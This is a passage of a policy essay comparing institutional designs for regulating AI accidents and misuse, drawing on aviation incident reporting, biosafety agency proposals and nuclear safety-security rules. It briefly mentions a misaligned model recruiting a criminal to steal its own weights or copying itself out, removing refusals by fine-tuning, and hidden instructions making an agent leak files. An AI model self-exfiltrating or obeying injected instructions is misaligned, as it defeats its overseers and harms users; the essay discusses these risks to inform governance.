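The hardest problem with misalignment is that people may be unable to tell whether a very capable model's work is good. One proposal is to have two copies of the model criticise each other's answers in front of a human judge. A second safeguard is to assume that training has failed and treat the model like an employee who might be a spy.

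Mistakes need only ordinary safety engineering. For example, when one system controlled the cooling of data centres, other software checked its decisions before they took effect. A single developer cannot fix structural risks, and Shah and colleagues leave them aside.

This is good evidence that one set of precautions can't cover every risk. It is weaker evidence for dividing accidents from misuse, because the largest gap in the scheme is between mistakes, which involve no adversary, and misuse and misalignment, which do. The adversary is human in misuse and artificial in misalignment, but many of the defences are the same, including monitoring, access limits and tests in which people play the adversary. An agency for accidents would be responsible for both mistakes and misalignment, and would need to hire security specialists for misalignment. Shah and colleagues also expect that defences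 strong enough to stop an adversary will usually prevent harm from mistakes too, which is a reason to keep the work together.

They also expect many cases to be mixtures of the four areas, and do not present the areas as a way of sorting cases. One example they give is a misaligned model that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights. They recommend using the defences against both risks in such a case. A company can do that easily, but two agencies would first have to agree on who was in charge.

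A related argument is that safety and security work require different knowledge. In *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, edited by Bieder and Pettersen Gould (2020), David Brooks and Michael Coole compared what corporate security staff and workplace safety staff need to know. Both professions manage risk and can use the same international standard for it. But safety staff start from hazards and study injuries and human error, while security staff start from hostile people and study crime. Brooks and Coole concluded that merging the two professions would dilute both. This probably applies less to AI, because someone who studies misaligned models has more in common with a security analyst than a factory safety inspector does.

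### Openness and secrecy

In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington in cloud and turbulence misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly survived. They reported it to their company, which warned its other pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

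The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by planning a national system for reporting such incidents. It soon realized that pilots would be reluctant to report their errors to an agency that could punish them. As NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* recounts, the FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to run the system. It opened in 1976 and received more than 558,000 reports in roughly its first 26 years. NASA removes names before passing on what it learns.

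Several writers want something similar for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the NASA system as an example of how confidentiality can encourage reporting. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reports under the EU's AI Act from legal liability and to set up independent investigators. It warns that companies tend to suppress reports, or regulators tend to politicise them, when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate.

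Fear of lawsuits, like fear of punishment, can discourage companies from disclosing what went wrong. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), companies that suffer cyberattacks sometimes suppress the findings of their own investigations because the findings could become evidence of negligence. The paper recommends a government database to which AI companies could report anonymously.

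Preventing misuse often requires more secrecy than preventing accidents does, and more scrutiny of individuals. If a company announces that a certain way of phrasing requests gets dangerous answers out of its model, other developers can fix the same weakness, but criminals can try to exploit it first. Investigators don't tell suspects what they know. Employers vet staff and watch them for signs of theft, and prosecutors need evidence that identifies people. Bieder and Pettersen Gould see a conflict between secrecy and openness even in research, where security specialists may need to keep results confidential and safety specialists want to publish as much as possible.

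In the same book, the political scientist Paul Schulman describes how safety and security conflict inside organisations. Safe operation of a complicated plant depends on staff in different departments talking freely about what might go wrong. Security requires managers to restrict that information to keep it from enemies, who may include employees. If one agency asks a laboratory's staff to admit their errors and also investigates them as possible thieves, they will probably admit less. The best place in biology to look for evidence of this is the select agent rules, which carry criminal penalties.

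Aviation is an inexact precedent, though. The FAA handed over its reporting system because it had the power to punish honest mistakes as well as crimes. That power conflicted with learning from mistakes, and an agency that dealt only with accidents would face the same conflict if it could impose fines. The scheme also protects pilots who report near misses, but not those who report crashes. Under the federal rule that NASA (2016) quotes, the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone, but information about accidents and criminal offences is "wholly excluded" from the scheme.

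European aviation law combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details and protects people who report honest errors. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) takes this as proof that the law can require reports without punishing the people who make them, and suggests a similar approach for the AI Act. If that is right, the rules about how an agency may use reports could matter as much as which agency receives them.

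### Who takes the blame

An agency with several jobs can excuse failure at one by pointing to the others. If a single AI regulator spent the year on fraud and missed a series of malfunctioning AI agents, its director could tell the legislature that fraud was the priority. The director of an agency responsible only for accidents could not use that excuse.

Tirole (2023) makes the general argument for separate institutions in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, which discusses whether central banks should fight climate change. He draws on the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who thought that agencies work best with a clear mission and should mostly refuse tasks unlike their main one. A clear mission helps an agency hire specialists, and outsiders can tell what it was trying to do and whether it succeeded. Some tasks contradict each other, as when a government asks an electricity company both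 to sell more power and to teach its customers to use less.

A new mission can also displace an old one. If the budget doesn't grow, leaders have to take staff from existing work, and Tirole expects them to favour whatever matters to the politicians who influence their careers. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) uses a formal model to support the broader point that officials have weaker incentives when their agency has several missions, especially if outsiders can't tell which one it is pursuing. The British AI institute seems to have avoided displacing its old mission after it changed its name.

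Tirole is equally worried about too many agencies sharing one problem. If the environment ministry, the central bank, the competition authority and the courts are all responsible for the climate, it may turn out that none of them is. Separate AI agencies would avoid this only if each incident clearly belonged to one of them. When an attacker's hidden instructions make an AI agent leak its user's files, the accident agency can blame the attacker and the misuse agency can blame the faulty software. Someone above both agencies would have to settle the dispute, as a prime minister does when two ministries disagree. Tirole accepts that one agency with both missions can settle such conflicts more easily.

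A narrow mandate makes an agency's failures visible only if they happen often enough to judge its performance. An accident agency would soon have a record, but a misuse agency could go ten years without a biological attack, and nobody would know whether that was due to its competence or to luck.

### From separate methods to separate agencies

Most writers on safety and security do not recommend two agencies. Lin and colleagues insist on defining safety and security separately but call for unified risk management, with safety engineers and security experts on the same teams. Shah and colleagues leave governance out of their paper. Schulman concludes that organisations should manage safety and security together, partly so that neither undermines the other.

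The need for separate methods justifies separate agencies only if using both methods in one agency makes at least one of them work worse, and if that loss outweighs the difficulty of coordinating two agencies. One objection is that organisations often combine different methods. The British institute already does, as *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes.

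The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* also favours one institute for both. It compares worrying only about misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane but not whether it is safe. That is a good reason not to neglect accidents, but two well-funded agencies, one for each risk, wouldn't neglect them either.

The objection defeats the first two arguments. If attackers and faults call for different calculations and remedies, a single regulator can hire specialists in each and put them in separate teams. The argument about blame still holds in part. A legislature could expose neglect by making the agency publish separate budgets and results for each risk, but the same director would still choose which risk to prioritize when staff were short.

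The argument about openness is the strongest, because it depends on what people outside the agency believe. The FAA could have opened a confidential office in its own building and promised that inspectors would never see the files, but it judged that pilots would not trust that promise. An engineer at an AI company who is deciding whether to report that an agent got into a customer's accounts may also distrust a regulator that can fine her employer.

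But this engineer needs a reporting body with no power to punish, and such a body could take reports of suspected attacks as well as accidents. Excluding crimes from its protection would do little harm, since the person who reports a break-in usually didn't commit it. Deciding what to publish would be harder. NASA can warn every pilot about a confusing approach to an airport without helping anyone crash a plane, but a warning about a weakness in an AI model might have to go only to the companies that can fix it.

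## The case for a single institution

Supporters of a single institution think that accidents and misuse are too closely connected to regulate separately. Most of their arguments come from biology, where several groups have drawn up plans for such a body. One argument is specific to AI and concerns how developers train their models.

### Safeguards that work against both risks

*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes how measures against accidents and deliberate misuse overlap. Laboratories track dangerous materials and control who can reach them mainly to prevent theft, but this also prevents accidents because someone monitors the materials and only trained people handle them. Safety training, physical containment and near-miss reporting are mainly meant to prevent accidents, but they also make it harder to do forbidden work unnoticed.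 If everyone in a laboratory knows the normal procedure for handling a pathogen, a colleague who ignores it will stand out.

Discussion of AI and biology has mostly focused on misuse, and GovAI wants more attention to accidents. AI lets more people attempt more ambitious experiments, so accidents may increase even if the number of terrorists does not.

Many of the newcomers will be what GovAI calls "grey zone" actors, who work at the edges of the normal rules with harmless or unclear intentions. They include hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and new companies with no safety staff. One company in Reedley, California, was illegally storing human pathogens without proper precautions, and the authorities found it only by luck. Two separate agencies might both fail to act on such a company, because the accident agency might consider it a police matter and the misuse agency might see no sign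 of a plot.

GovAI gives priority to four proposals:

- People who want access to AI models with high-risk biological capabilities, or to other controlled tools, should first have to show that they meet biosafety standards.
- A central registry should collect incidents and near misses involving AI and biology, with an agreed way of classifying them. It would build on existing schemes, such as the select agent program, but take reports from more people.
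- Insurers, funders and investors should consider biosafety standards when they decide whom to back.
- Self-driving laboratories, where machines run experiments with little human involvement, should have containment standards and rules on when to halt an experiment for review.

An AI company that offers a biology model only to vetted users is mainly trying to keep out people with bad intentions. GovAI's proposal on access would have the company also ask whether a well-meaning user can work safely. The same application form could cover both questions, but if separate agencies set the standards, they would have to agree on the form.

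GovAI does not claim that biosafety can replace targeted measures against the worst attacks. Better training in university laboratories does little to stop a government from building a weapon in a secret facility. The overlap between preventing accidents and preventing attacks is probably greatest for insiders and amateurs, who work in or near places a regulator can inspect.

Some of this also applies to AI. A log of everything an agent does helps engineers trace a fault and investigators trace an intruder.

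### Too many regulators

At least eight federal programs share responsibility for the safety and security of American biological research, and nobody is in charge of them all. The count comes from *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership*, a Texas A&M University white paper by Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025). In *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a bipartisan body that includes members of Congress, found that different offices inspect laboratories on different schedules and ask the same questions. Many of the agencies treat this work as secondary and have little incentive to do it well. The government took 13 years to update its guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which is meant to stop customers from buying the genetic material of dangerous organisms.

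The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, blames the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where it is easiest to look. Each agency notices the problems its own rules can deal with. A scientist whose pathogen isn't on the select agent list may conclude that the work raises no security concerns. The federation thinks the kind of agency it wants would have introduced DNA screening in 18 months instead of two decades. Nobody can check that, and a large new agency might have been slow too.

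These are good arguments against having eight programs, but weaker ones against having two. The American programs differ mostly in whom they fund, which organisms they cover and which department they belong to. Two agencies with authority over every laboratory, one for accidents and one for misuse, could close most of the same gaps, though each would still send its own inspectors to the same laboratories.

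### Plans for a single biological agency

David Gillum, who has worked in biosafety for more than 30 years, argues for a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency in *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, a 2025 essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. The agency would take over the select agent program and pathogen import permits, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture now handle. It would also take over the Department of Transportation's rules on shipping infectious material, review dual-use research and oversee DNA screening. The Environmental Protection Agency would remain responsible for the environmental effects of modified microbes used outside containment.

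The new agency could set binding standards for high-containment laboratories, keep a national register of them, inspect them and take action against violators. Its authority would cover private and classified research as well as federally funded work. It could fund safety research but not high-risk experiments. It would be independent of the federal agencies that fund biology, which currently oversee much of the research they pay for and so have a reason to be lenient.

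Gillum describes a routine experiment that unexpectedly changes a common gut bacterium in a way that can make it more harmful. An inexperienced scientist may not notice the change, so the danger at this stage is an accident. Once the laboratory publishes its results, someone elsewhere could use them to cause harm deliberately. A checklist of dangerous organisms wouldn't have flagged the project, because the bacterium is so common. Gillum therefore wants oversight from the first proposal to publication, and an agency that did this would encounter both risks in the same project.

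The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation, has also called on Congress to create a national agency. The four proposals differ mainly in where the agency would sit and what else it would do.

| Proposal | Place in government | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency | Independent agency | Also oversees the shipping of infectious material and the care of laboratory animals |
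| Snyder and colleagues | Independent agency that reports to the President | Has a separate board for reports that carry no penalty |
| National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology | New body in the Commerce Department | Starts with select agents and DNA screening, takes on other rules over time and funds new safety tools |
| NTI | Independent agency | Works with CAISI, the American AI testing center, on biological risks from AI |

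The proposals conflict over the Commerce Department. The commission considers Commerce the logical place for the agency, partly because it is used to promoting innovation. Snyder and colleagues want the agency to be separate from any department that funds, conducts or promotes biological research, which seems to rule out Commerce. Congress faces the same choice on AI, since all three main bills would put their regulator in Commerce.

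The four proposals are not independent findings, because the commission cites both earlier plans and NTI says it agrees with the commission. There is also little evidence that a single agency would prevent more accidents or attacks. Snyder and colleagues point out that research productivity in Switzerland, Britain and Canada matches or exceeds America's, and that Canada has a single regulator for biosafety and biosecurity. This suggests that consolidation need not hold science back, but it doesn't show that laboratories in those countries are safer. Snyder and colleagues also concede that hardly anyone has studied whether existing American requirements work.

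Congress has not enacted any of these plans. The closest it has come is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced on 29 January. Most of the bill is about DNA screening, but it would also give the White House science office 90 days to assess federal oversight of biosafety and biosecurity and plan improvements. The office would then have to advise Congress on which powers belong in one body and whether that requires a new one. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) calls this a first practical step.

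Neither this bill nor its counterpart in the House had become law by 12 November, when NTI published *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* NTI hoped that Congress would pass a combined version early in its next term. A week before the article was published, the White House had issued a stricter policy on DNA screening, with penalties for violations. The policy applies only to recipients of federal research money, so private laboratories can still buy from suppliers that don't screen.

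The United States has had a weaker version of such a body since 2004, when the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety* (2026), a set of replies to Gillum in Issues in Science and Technology, a program director at the National Academies writes that the board was meant to be the kind of body Gillum wants. The board wrote criteria and guidelines for dual-use research, but it can only advise agencies, which are free to ignore it.

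### When reducing one risk increases the other

Training a model to do what people want can make it more useful to criminals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly have this effect. They are mainly concerned with future AI that would be better than humans at practically all intellectual work, but they think a milder form of the problem may already exist.

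One argument for a single institution begins with an unaligned model. Such a model may be dangerous in its own right, but a would-be dictator couldn't rely on it to carry out a twenty-step plan, because it might do something else at step three. Alignment removes this obstacle by making the model predictable and responsive to instructions.

One common method of training AI models uses human ratings. People compare answers and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Developers usually want the main model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty are as useful to someone planning a poisoning as to any other user. Only harmlessness, which makes the model refuse dangerous requests, hinders the poisoner.

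Users can often get round these refusals. Some word a request so that being helpful conflicts with being harmless, and the model helps. Anyone able to train the model further can remove the refusals with a small amount of new data, and an attacker who does this still has a helpful, honest model.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that failing to prevent misuse is different from making it more likely. But they think a model without training in helpfulness and honesty would be much less dangerous.

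The same techniques also work for bad aims, so whoever controls a model later can use them to undo a developer's efforts to make it behave well. How much an attacker can do depends on access. Anyone with a chat window can try a cleverly worded request, but changing a model's behaviour through ratings requires permission to train it, and altering the patterns inside it requires access to its internal workings. A thief who steals the weights or a government that coerces the developer's staff can do all of this. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a method in which a model provides the ratings instead of people, acknowledges that the method could make harmful systems easier to train.

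The conflict is clearest with corrigibility, which means that people can correct a system after building it. Safety researchers want this because a model with the wrong aims is less dangerous if its developers can still change them, but someone who stole the model could change them too. A model that nobody could redirect would be useless to the thief, but its developers couldn't fix any bad aims they had given it by mistake.

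Suppose an agency responsible only for accidents required every powerful model to accept corrections from whoever was running it. The rule would reduce accidents, but it would also let a thief alter a stolen model, which the agency would have no reason to consider. An agency responsible only for misuse could make the opposite mistake and demand models that nobody can retrain, even though both agencies would be doing their jobs properly. A single institution would be responsible for both risks, so it would have a reason to require better protection against theft before it made models easier to correct.

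It is less clear how often this conflict would arise. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think it is inevitable, and they admit that their argument is speculative. Research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, could block some attacks without making the model more obedient. They also think that most government measures reduce both risks, or at least reduce one without increasing the other. Their examples include outside risk assessments before release, clear liability rules, customer identity checks, and anything that slows the race between developers.

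An agency with a narrow mandate could adopt all of these safely. It would be more likely to make mistakes when funding or requiring particular technical methods, or when deciding whether developers could publish their models' weights. Publication helps independent researchers study safety and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but it also gives more people the chance to misuse the model. The British institute, which funds alignment research, can ask its own misuse team about such side effects. Separate agencies could consult each other, but each could ignore the other's advice more easily than its own duties.

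### One agency to capture

Anyone who gains control of a single regulator controls the oversight of both risks. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, among the main challenges for American policy on DNA screening. Political parties could do as much damage as companies. In another reply to Gillum, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute warns that biosecurity has become partisan and that policies that change every four years cannot build the necessary expertise. A hostile administration that gutted a single agency would weaken protection against both accidents and attacks.

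Supporters of a single agency have some answers to this. The Federation of American Scientists wants people from several sectors to help decide what counts as dangerous, so that no one industry or profession dominates. Snyder and colleagues would have the agency publish as much of its reasoning as security and privacy allow, and would let laboratories appeal to a board that includes outside experts.

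These measures should help against industry, but less against politicians. The agency that Snyder and colleagues propose would report directly to the President. The commission's version would also have a cabinet secretary above it, in a department that promotes business. But separate agencies might not be much safer, because a president who wanted to weaken one could usually weaken the other.

### Reporting mistakes to an enforcer

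Scientists may not admit their mistakes to an agency that can punish them. The FAA thought pilots would keep quiet for the same reason. Supporters of a single agency accept this, and several want a way to report incidents without penalty. The commission proposes a no-fault system for industry and universities. Gillum wants a national anonymous reporting system modelled on those in aviation, shipping and nuclear power, and hopes scientists will come to see the agency as a partner.

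Besides the regulator, Snyder and colleagues would create a semi-independent National Bioresponsibility Incident Board to receive reports of safety incidents, security incidents and near misses. Nobody could use a report as the basis for a penalty or a civil judgment, except in cases of recklessness, intentional misconduct or fraud. The board could also investigate what had gone wrong if a laboratory asked for help.

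The regulator would treat most violations as a chance to learn. It would put more pressure on institutions that refused to fix a problem, delayed fixing it, or repeated it, and would go straight to penalties only for reckless or deliberate wrongdoing. A separate office would answer questions about the rules, and laboratories that followed its advice would have legal protection.

The exceptions could still discourage people from reporting accidents. A scientist who has lost a vial can't be sure whether investigators will call it recklessness. The commission also wants its new body to keep close ties with the FBI, which won't reassure her.

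But investigators of misuse also need people to talk to them. In a reply to Gillum, a former FBI agent who worked on biosecurity for two decades writes that, in his experience, the earliest warnings came from scientists and their colleagues, never from pathogen lists or fixed rules. A graduate student might notice an odd pattern, or a manager might see work that didn't match its stated purpose. This is one person's experience, but if it is typical, an agency that frightens scientists will catch fewer criminals and prevent fewer accidents. A separate agency for misuse would have the same problem.

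Under the plan from Snyder and colleagues, the incident board would handle both accidents and security lapses, so the scientist with the missing vial would have only one office to call. The plan does not strictly create a single institution, because the board would be partly independent of the regulator.

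## The case for one regulator with two divisions

The third design is a compromise in which one law would create a single regulator with an accident division and a misuse division. Each division would have its own experts and a budget that the director couldn't transfer to the other. Before the regulator issued a rule written by one division, the other would check how the rule affected the risk it handles. For example, the misuse division would review any rule the accident division wrote to make models easier to correct.

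One regulator with two divisions would let experts on accidents and experts on malicious actors keep their own methods, while a single director could settle their disputes. But the regulator could still fine companies, so this design would also need a separate reporting body without that power.

### Safety and security at nuclear plants

Nuclear power is the best working model for the duty to check one risk against the other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes international standards for nuclear safety, uses "safety" for preventing accidents and limiting their effects, and "security" for dealing with theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. In 2010, its International Nuclear Safety Group published a report on how the two interact, *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-24).

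Many features of a nuclear plant protect against both accidents and sabotage. The containment structure around a reactor keeps radioactive material in after an accident and also protects the reactor from attack. Engineers design safety systems to keep working if one set of equipment fails, so a saboteur would have to disable several sets.

Other features reduce one risk but increase the other. A barrier that delays intruders can also delay firefighters or trap workers. Guards firing from some positions could hit critical safety equipment. Maintenance staff who cut the power to part of a plant may also switch off its surveillance cameras.

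INSAG-24 recommends that governments and regulators make sure safety and security rules don't compromise each other. Many countries do this through a single regulator, and INSAG considers a formal consultation system essential where there are two. The report doesn't call for protected budgets or separate divisions, so it supports only part of the design. It was mainly the work of safety experts. Security advisers helped, but according to the foreword, the report doesn't necessarily reflect their views. The chairs of both the safety and security advisory groups signed the foreword to a later joint report (IAEA, 2023).

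In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates both the safety and the security of commercial reactors. Its *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) turned orders issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001 into general rules and added new requirements. Section 73.58 of the NRC's regulations, *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors*, addresses conflicts between safety and security by requiring a plant operator to "assess and manage the potential for adverse effects on safety and security" before changing the plant or its security arrangements.

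The rule applies to planned and unplanned changes, including repairs, new procedures and new assignments for guards, according to the text on FindLaw. If the company that runs a plant finds a possible conflict between safety and security, it must tell the relevant staff and act to maintain both. An AI law could give developers the same duty, but the two-division design would also make the regulator check its own rules for such conflicts.

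### A door that must open and stay shut

Emergency exits are a simple example of such a conflict. Under eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, the exits from a plant's vital areas, such as the control room and the spent fuel pool, must have intrusion detectors and locks that still let people out quickly. Authorised emergency staff must also be able to get in promptly.

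Suppose a plant's security manager wants to replace one of these exits with a heavier door that locks on both sides, because an intruder could break through the existing door too quickly. The review might go like this:

1. The manager submits the plan before anyone orders the door, because it would change both the building and its security.
2. Security staff work out how long the door must hold an intruder until armed guards arrive. Safety staff work out how fast people must be able to leave in a fire, and who might need to get in.
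3. The two groups compare their answers. The new door would hold long enough, but it would trap workers. They tell the control room, the guards and the fire crew about the problem.
4. They choose a strong door that stays locked from the outside but opens from the inside when someone pushes a bar. For firefighters, they write a procedure under which a guard meets the crew with a key.
5. A worker could still open the door from inside for an accomplice, so they add an alarm that sounds whenever someone pushes the bar. They also post a guard at the opening while builders replace the old door.
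6. Guards and firefighters practise together to find out whether the arrangement works. INSAG-24 suggests an exercise in which intruders enter a plant and try to cause an accident, so that both groups have to respond at once.

Two regulators could also arrive at the push-bar door, but only if the one considering the heavy door thought to ask the other. When a conflict has no such solution, INSAG-24 recommends whatever minimises the overall risk to the public. This is difficult to apply because, as the report acknowledges, the probability of an attack is hard to estimate, so someone has to make a judgment.

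AI companies have a similar problem with access to model weights. Researchers looking for misalignment may need to study a model's internal workings, but everyone with access to the weights could steal them. Companies might solve this by letting researchers run experiments on company computers, with controls that stop them from copying the weights.

Nuclear power is still an imperfect model for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, many of them about weapons and arms control. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has many more uses, is harder to detect and is developing quickly and unpredictably. Hatz nevertheless thinks the comparison can be useful, partly because it can show which policies would not work for AI.

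The speed of AI development matters most for this design. A plant might replace a door once in twenty years, while a developer might adjust a model or its safeguards every few weeks. An AI regulator couldn't review every change, so it would have to leave most reviews to developers and check a sample of those reviews.

### Dividing the work by task

The two divisions would also have to agree on who does what. They could sort incidents by whether anyone intended harm, but often nobody knows that at first. The alternative is to divide the work by task.

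*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides a basis for this structure. It follows two paths to biological harm, one in which a malicious actor makes and releases a pathogen or toxin, and one in which legitimate research leads to a laboratory accident. Both paths go from an idea through planning, acquiring materials and laboratory work to a release, and Batalis matches possible safeguards to each step.

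Some safeguards apply to both accidents and malicious actors. Controls on dangerous materials are one example, as supporters of a single institution argue. Pandemic preparation is another, because a country needs tests, treatments and medical supplies however an outbreak began.

Other safeguards work only against attacks or only against accidents. If an attacker has already prepared a pathogen, the main remaining protection is for police or intelligence agencies to find out and intervene. The ability to trace a pathogen to its source may deter a planned attack, but it can't deter an accident. For laboratory accidents, Batalis recommends more biosafety staff and research into questions such as how ageing affects containment materials.

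Disease surveillance may deter attackers by making their attacks less likely to succeed, and it gives early warning of any outbreak, whatever the cause. A government could do both with one surveillance system, although the people who run it would have to know what experts on accidents and experts on malicious actors each need.

Batalis advises policymakers to identify which scenario a measure is meant for before choosing it. The report also calls for more coordination between American agencies but doesn't propose a single regulator. Its mapping can help a government decide which tasks belong together, whether one agency or several do them.

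The table below is this report's own application of the approach to AI, not a finding by CSET, although Batalis discusses some of the same measures for AI models used in biology, including tests before release and checks on users.

| Task | Who would lead | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | Shared team | The same test shows what a criminal could do with the model and what the model could do by itself |
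| Protection of model weights | Shared team | A thief could steal the weights, or a misaligned model could copy itself out |
| Emergency response | Shared team | Responders have to stop the harm before they know its cause |
| User vetting | Misuse division | The main aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would abuse them |
| Threat intelligence | Misuse division | The work requires secret information about hostile people and groups |
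| Alignment audits | Accident division | Auditors look for aims that the developer did not intend |
| Failure analysis | Accident division | Investigators need technical knowledge of how systems go wrong, and staff who will talk to them |

The shared team would need its own budget, or each division would be tempted to leave the costs to the other. If most of the regulator's money went to shared testing and emergency response, the regulator would work much like a single institution with two specialist offices.

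The divisions would have to pass cases to each other. An alignment audit might reveal that someone had tampered with a model's training data, and the accident division would need help from people who know how attackers work. User vetting might turn up an honest applicant who didn't know how to use a dangerous model safely.

### When coordination becomes paperwork

A duty to coordinate can become a form that someone signs after the real decisions have been made. A regulator can also weaken the duty. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, would remove section 73.58. Operators would instead be subject to a shorter requirement, elsewhere in the regulations, to evaluate and manage changes so that they don't harm safety or security. The NRC considers the current level of detail more suitable for guidance, which doesn't bind operators as a regulation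 does.

The proposal is part of the NRC's response to a May 2025 executive order, in which President Trump told it to revise its regulations and reduce unnecessary burdens. Removing section 73.58 is a small part of a large package. The NRC would also drop the requirement for at least ten armed responders at each site and cut required tactical drills from four a year to two. It estimates that the package would save the industry and the agency a combined $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it values future savings.

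The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the existing security rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". In a May timeline, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gave 11 January 2027 as the publication date for the final rule.

The NRC may be right that the rule is too detailed. The basic duty would survive, and an operator can work through a long list of changes without thinking hard about any of them. But an inspector can more easily prove that an operator skipped a specific step than that it managed a conflict badly. The more important lesson for AI is that the NRC can make this change without a vote in Congress, because the duty is in its own regulations.

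An agency can narrow even a check that Congress has written into law. The Atomic Energy Act established the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, independent experts who advise the NRC on reactor safety. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that would focus the committee's reviews on new kinds of reactor and other significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change, and its members may well do better work on fewer cases. But an AI regulator could use a similar rule to exempt most of its decisions from review.

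### What the law would have to say

An AI law could guard against this by requiring the two divisions to coordinate on every binding rule. It would also have to specify what a review must cover, including the rule's likely effect on the other division's risk and any less damaging alternatives. The division that didn't draft the rule should write the review, because drafters have little reason to look for faults in their own work. The regulator would publish the review with the rule, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

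If the law allowed it, a court could then strike down a rule that had skipped its review. Judges can easily tell when a review is missing, but they are less able to assess its technical quality. An outside auditor could therefore examine a sample of reviews each year and count how many had led to changes, because if none had, the reviews would probably be a formality.

Reviews also take time, and a division could use them to block rules it disliked. The law could set a deadline, such as 30 days, after which the director would decide and give written reasons. In an emergency, the regulator could issue a rule immediately and review it afterwards.

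The divisions' budgets need protection as well. American agencies generally can't move money from one appropriation to another unless a law permits it, but they have more freedom to move money within a single appropriation. Congress would therefore have to give each division its own appropriation, and the shared team a third. If Congress gave the regulator one sum and asked the director to split it fairly, the director could shift money from one division to the other after the next scare.

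A director could also evade a protected budget by leaving jobs unfilled, or by lending accident investigators to the misuse division while the accident division still paid their salaries. To prevent this, the law could set a minimum number of specialists for each division and require the division heads to report vacancies and staff loans directly to Congress.

Strict budgets could keep the regulator from moving people quickly if one risk suddenly became much worse. The law could allow temporary transfers that ended after a few months unless Congress renewed them. But Congress could still cut both budgets, and it would have very little evidence about how the two risks compare when deciding how much each division needed.

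## Whether intent can sort AI incidents

Two separate agencies would need a rule for deciding which of them takes a case. Intent is the obvious candidate because it distinguishes the two risks. The misuse agency would take cases in which somebody meant to do harm, and the accident agency would take the rest. This rule works for many ordinary crimes, but much less well for the AI incidents of 2026, in which software broke into computers that nobody had told it to attack.

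### Causes further back

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) object that classifying AI risks as accidents or misuse captures only the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. Policymakers then tend to focus on that step, for example by punishing the culprit, when changing something earlier in the chain might do more good.

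Their main example is a crash in early 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have been under the same pressure.

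These risks are called structural risks. They arise from incentives and circumstances that push even competent, well-meaning people towards dangerous choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare them to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. AI itself can also change the incentives. If it helped countries find each other's nuclear submarines and missiles, a government might fear losing its ability to retaliate and escalate first in a crisis. This could start a war even if nobody misused an AI system and no system failed.

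Under the intent rule, the Uber crash would go to the accident agency. That seems right, but an investigator who looked only at the last step would recommend leaving the brake on, and the company would still be under pressure to compromise safety in some other way. A third agency for structural risk wouldn't solve this. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse, so a structural agency could claim almost every case. It would be simpler to require every investigator to ask what incentives people were working under. The nuclear example is harder because there is no incident to report until the crisis has begun, so an office that waits for reports will learn of it too late.

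### Whether "accident" excuses negligence

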